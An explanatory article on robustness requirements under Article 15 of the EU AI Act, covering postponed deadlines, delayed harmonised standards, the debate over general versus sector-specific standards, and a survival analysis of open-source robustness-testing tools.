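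The phrase "as resilient as possible", taken literally, is also hard to apply to several kinds of change at once. In Ford and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training made a network much more accurate in noise but much less accurate in severe fog, so neither the adversarially trained network nor the ordinary one was more resilient in both conditions. Somebody has to decide which condition matters more, and the word "appropriate" allows for that decision.

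Makers can also achieve robustness through backup systems or fail-safe plans. A system that reads radiographs may therefore comply if it detects a poor image and passes it to a doctor, even if its network can't classify the image. The ISO draft also allows for this. If robustness depends on handing over control, testers can measure how well the system detects when it should do so.

Article 15 covers adversarial examples in a separate paragraph on cybersecurity, and requires measures against them "where appropriate". Attacks and corruptions therefore have different routes to compliance. A maker can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, as far as the product's declaration of conformity covers them. The maker can't use that route for failures caused by snow or a new scanner.

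Under the original Act, these rules would have applied from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the cut-off date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to street-sign readers in cars, which come under separate vehicle legislation, but the EU plans to add corresponding requirements to that legislation.

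Lawmakers gave late standards as one reason for postponing the rules. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the postponement is partly meant to ensure that companies have the standards before the rules take effect. European standards bodies write these harmonised standards at the Commission's request. The standards are voluntary, but the authorities presume that a maker who follows them complies with the law. The two main bodies, CEN and CENELEC, accepted the request in May 2023 and were due to deliver by 30 April 2025. By late 2025 the expected date was early 2026, and in July 2026 lawmakers still described the standards as delayed.

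### Rules for each field or for all

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that general standards won't be enough even when they arrive. In their view, a requirement has to specify both "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that must stay stable, and "robustness to what", the changes that the system must withstand.

They illustrate the first with a filter that selects videos safe for children. Precision, the share of approved videos that are harmless, matters more here than recall, the share of harmless videos that the filter approves. Suppose a filter receives 1,000 videos, 100 of them harmful, first in good quality and then blurred:

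| Videos | Harmless approved | Harmful approved | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good quality | 800 | 8 | 99% | 89% | 89% |
| Blurred | 600 | 6 | 99% | 67% | 69% |

Blur makes the filter stricter but no less safe. The filter is therefore robust to blur when measured by precision, but its accuracy falls by about 20 points. Under a general standard that prescribed accuracy, it would fail even though it protects children as well as before.

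Tamponi and colleagues name three "contextual drivers" that determine which changes matter: the use case, the data and the model. For example, noise and weather matter for pictures, and typing errors matter for text. To show how much the tests can differ, they compare two studies of networks that detect disease in medical images. One study attacked a classifier of kidney-cancer tissue with six methods at three strengths each. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest radiographs from Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both measured AUROC, which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

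The two research teams asked different questions, but that doesn't prove that the two products need different tests. The kidney-cancer team also took its training and test images from different sources, so a change of hospital matters there too. A tuberculosis classifier that accepts uploaded files could face an attacker. A general rule could require both makers to consider attacks and changes of hospital, and to justify leaving either out.

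Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered system. General standards would set the principles and terms. Standards for each field would list the relevant changes, their causes and possible remedies. A shared repository, run by the European standards bodies, would then recommend tests, benchmarks and "sandboxes", which are test environments that national authorities supervise. Makers could propose new methods and report their experience, which would keep the advice more current than a printed standard. Their contributions would be informative only, making it harder for them to promote tests they can easily pass.

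Tamponi and colleagues report that the Commission's Joint Research Centre favours a small number of requirements that apply across sectors, with additions for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. Such general standards are quicker to write and easier to maintain, a serious advantage when even these are late. A company that sells one image model to hospitals and factories can also use the same definitions and records for both.

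The Joint Research Centre also wants general requirements to be clear enough to guide the choice of tests for a specific use. Tamponi and colleagues consider this hardly feasible. They point out that the Commission itself asked for specifications for particular fields where relevant, and for at least a range of technical options. Their own proposal has a similar difficulty, because they want an exhaustive list of possible changes for each field but accept that nobody can identify every risk.

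The ISO draft suggests a way to divide the work between general and sector standards. Every field can use its procedure, because a radiograph reader and a video filter both need a stated domain, a threshold set in advance and records of the test. The choice of input changes and thresholds has to vary by field, and makers who choose their own have a reason to choose lenient ones. A radiology committee could require images from hospitals and scanners that supplied no training data, and set a maximum drop in performance for every maker. This seems the best argument for sector standards, and it doesn't require an exhaustive list of changes.

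EU law has moved partly in this direction. The July 2026 regulation moves AI in machinery to rules within machinery law. Under the regulation, the Commission is also expected to request further standards, based on the general standards, for makers who must follow both the AI Act and product legislation.

### Will the testing tools last?

Makers will also need software to run the tests, and much of it comes from small research projects. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) studied how long developers maintain such software. They started with 11 known tools and used 43 search terms to find others on the code-sharing site GitHub. They checked 334 candidates by hand and found 17 that were reusable tools for assessing robustness, which brought the total to 28.

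A tool counted as active if its main version had changed in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five tools were active, 22 were inactive, and the owners of one had archived it. The active tools included the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which had the most changes of any project in the sample. CleverHans was inactive, despite having more than 6,400 stars on GitHub, a sign of public interest.

Owotogbe and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate how long tools stay active. The method also uses data from tools that are still active. For example, if three of five tools became inactive after one, two and four years, and the other two are still active after three and six years, the estimate draws on all five.

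1. After the first year, four of the five are still active, or 80%.
2. At two years, one of the remaining four stops, leaving $80\%\times\frac34=60\%$.
3. The tool that is three years old leaves the calculation, because nobody knows how long it will last.
4. At four years, one of the remaining two stops, leaving $60\%\times\frac12=30\%$.

The median is four years, the first point at which the estimate is 50% or lower. For the 27 real tools that were not archived, the median was 40.63 months, and an estimated 30% were still active after five years. However, one passage in the paper gives a median of 34.7 months and a five-year figure of 25.5%. The two medians differ by almost exactly 180 days, so the lower one probably treats a tool as inactive from its last change, and the higher one from the end of the 180-day wait. Both sets of figures are rough because there are so few tools.

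An inactive tool can still work. AutoAttack counts as inactive because its last change was in 2023, but testers use it as a fixed set of attacks, and frequent changes would make old and new results harder to compare. However, inactive tools may not work with newer versions of the software they depend on, and they won't include newer attacks. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore advise testers to record a tool's exact version, its settings and the software it runs with.

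Most of the tools test only attacks, so they are more useful for Article 15's cybersecurity paragraph than for its paragraph on errors and faults. The search may exaggerate this imbalance, because its terms came from established tools, many of them built for attacks. The search was also for software, while much of the evidence on corruptions and shifts comes from datasets such as ImageNet-C and WILDS.

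The ISO draft would require makers to keep testing a network while it is in use, so it would matter how long testing tools stay active. A hospital may use a radiograph reader for ten years, about three times as long as the median tool stayed active. The reader's maker could preserve the original test software to keep results comparable, but would also have to add newer attacks to find weaknesses that the original ones miss.
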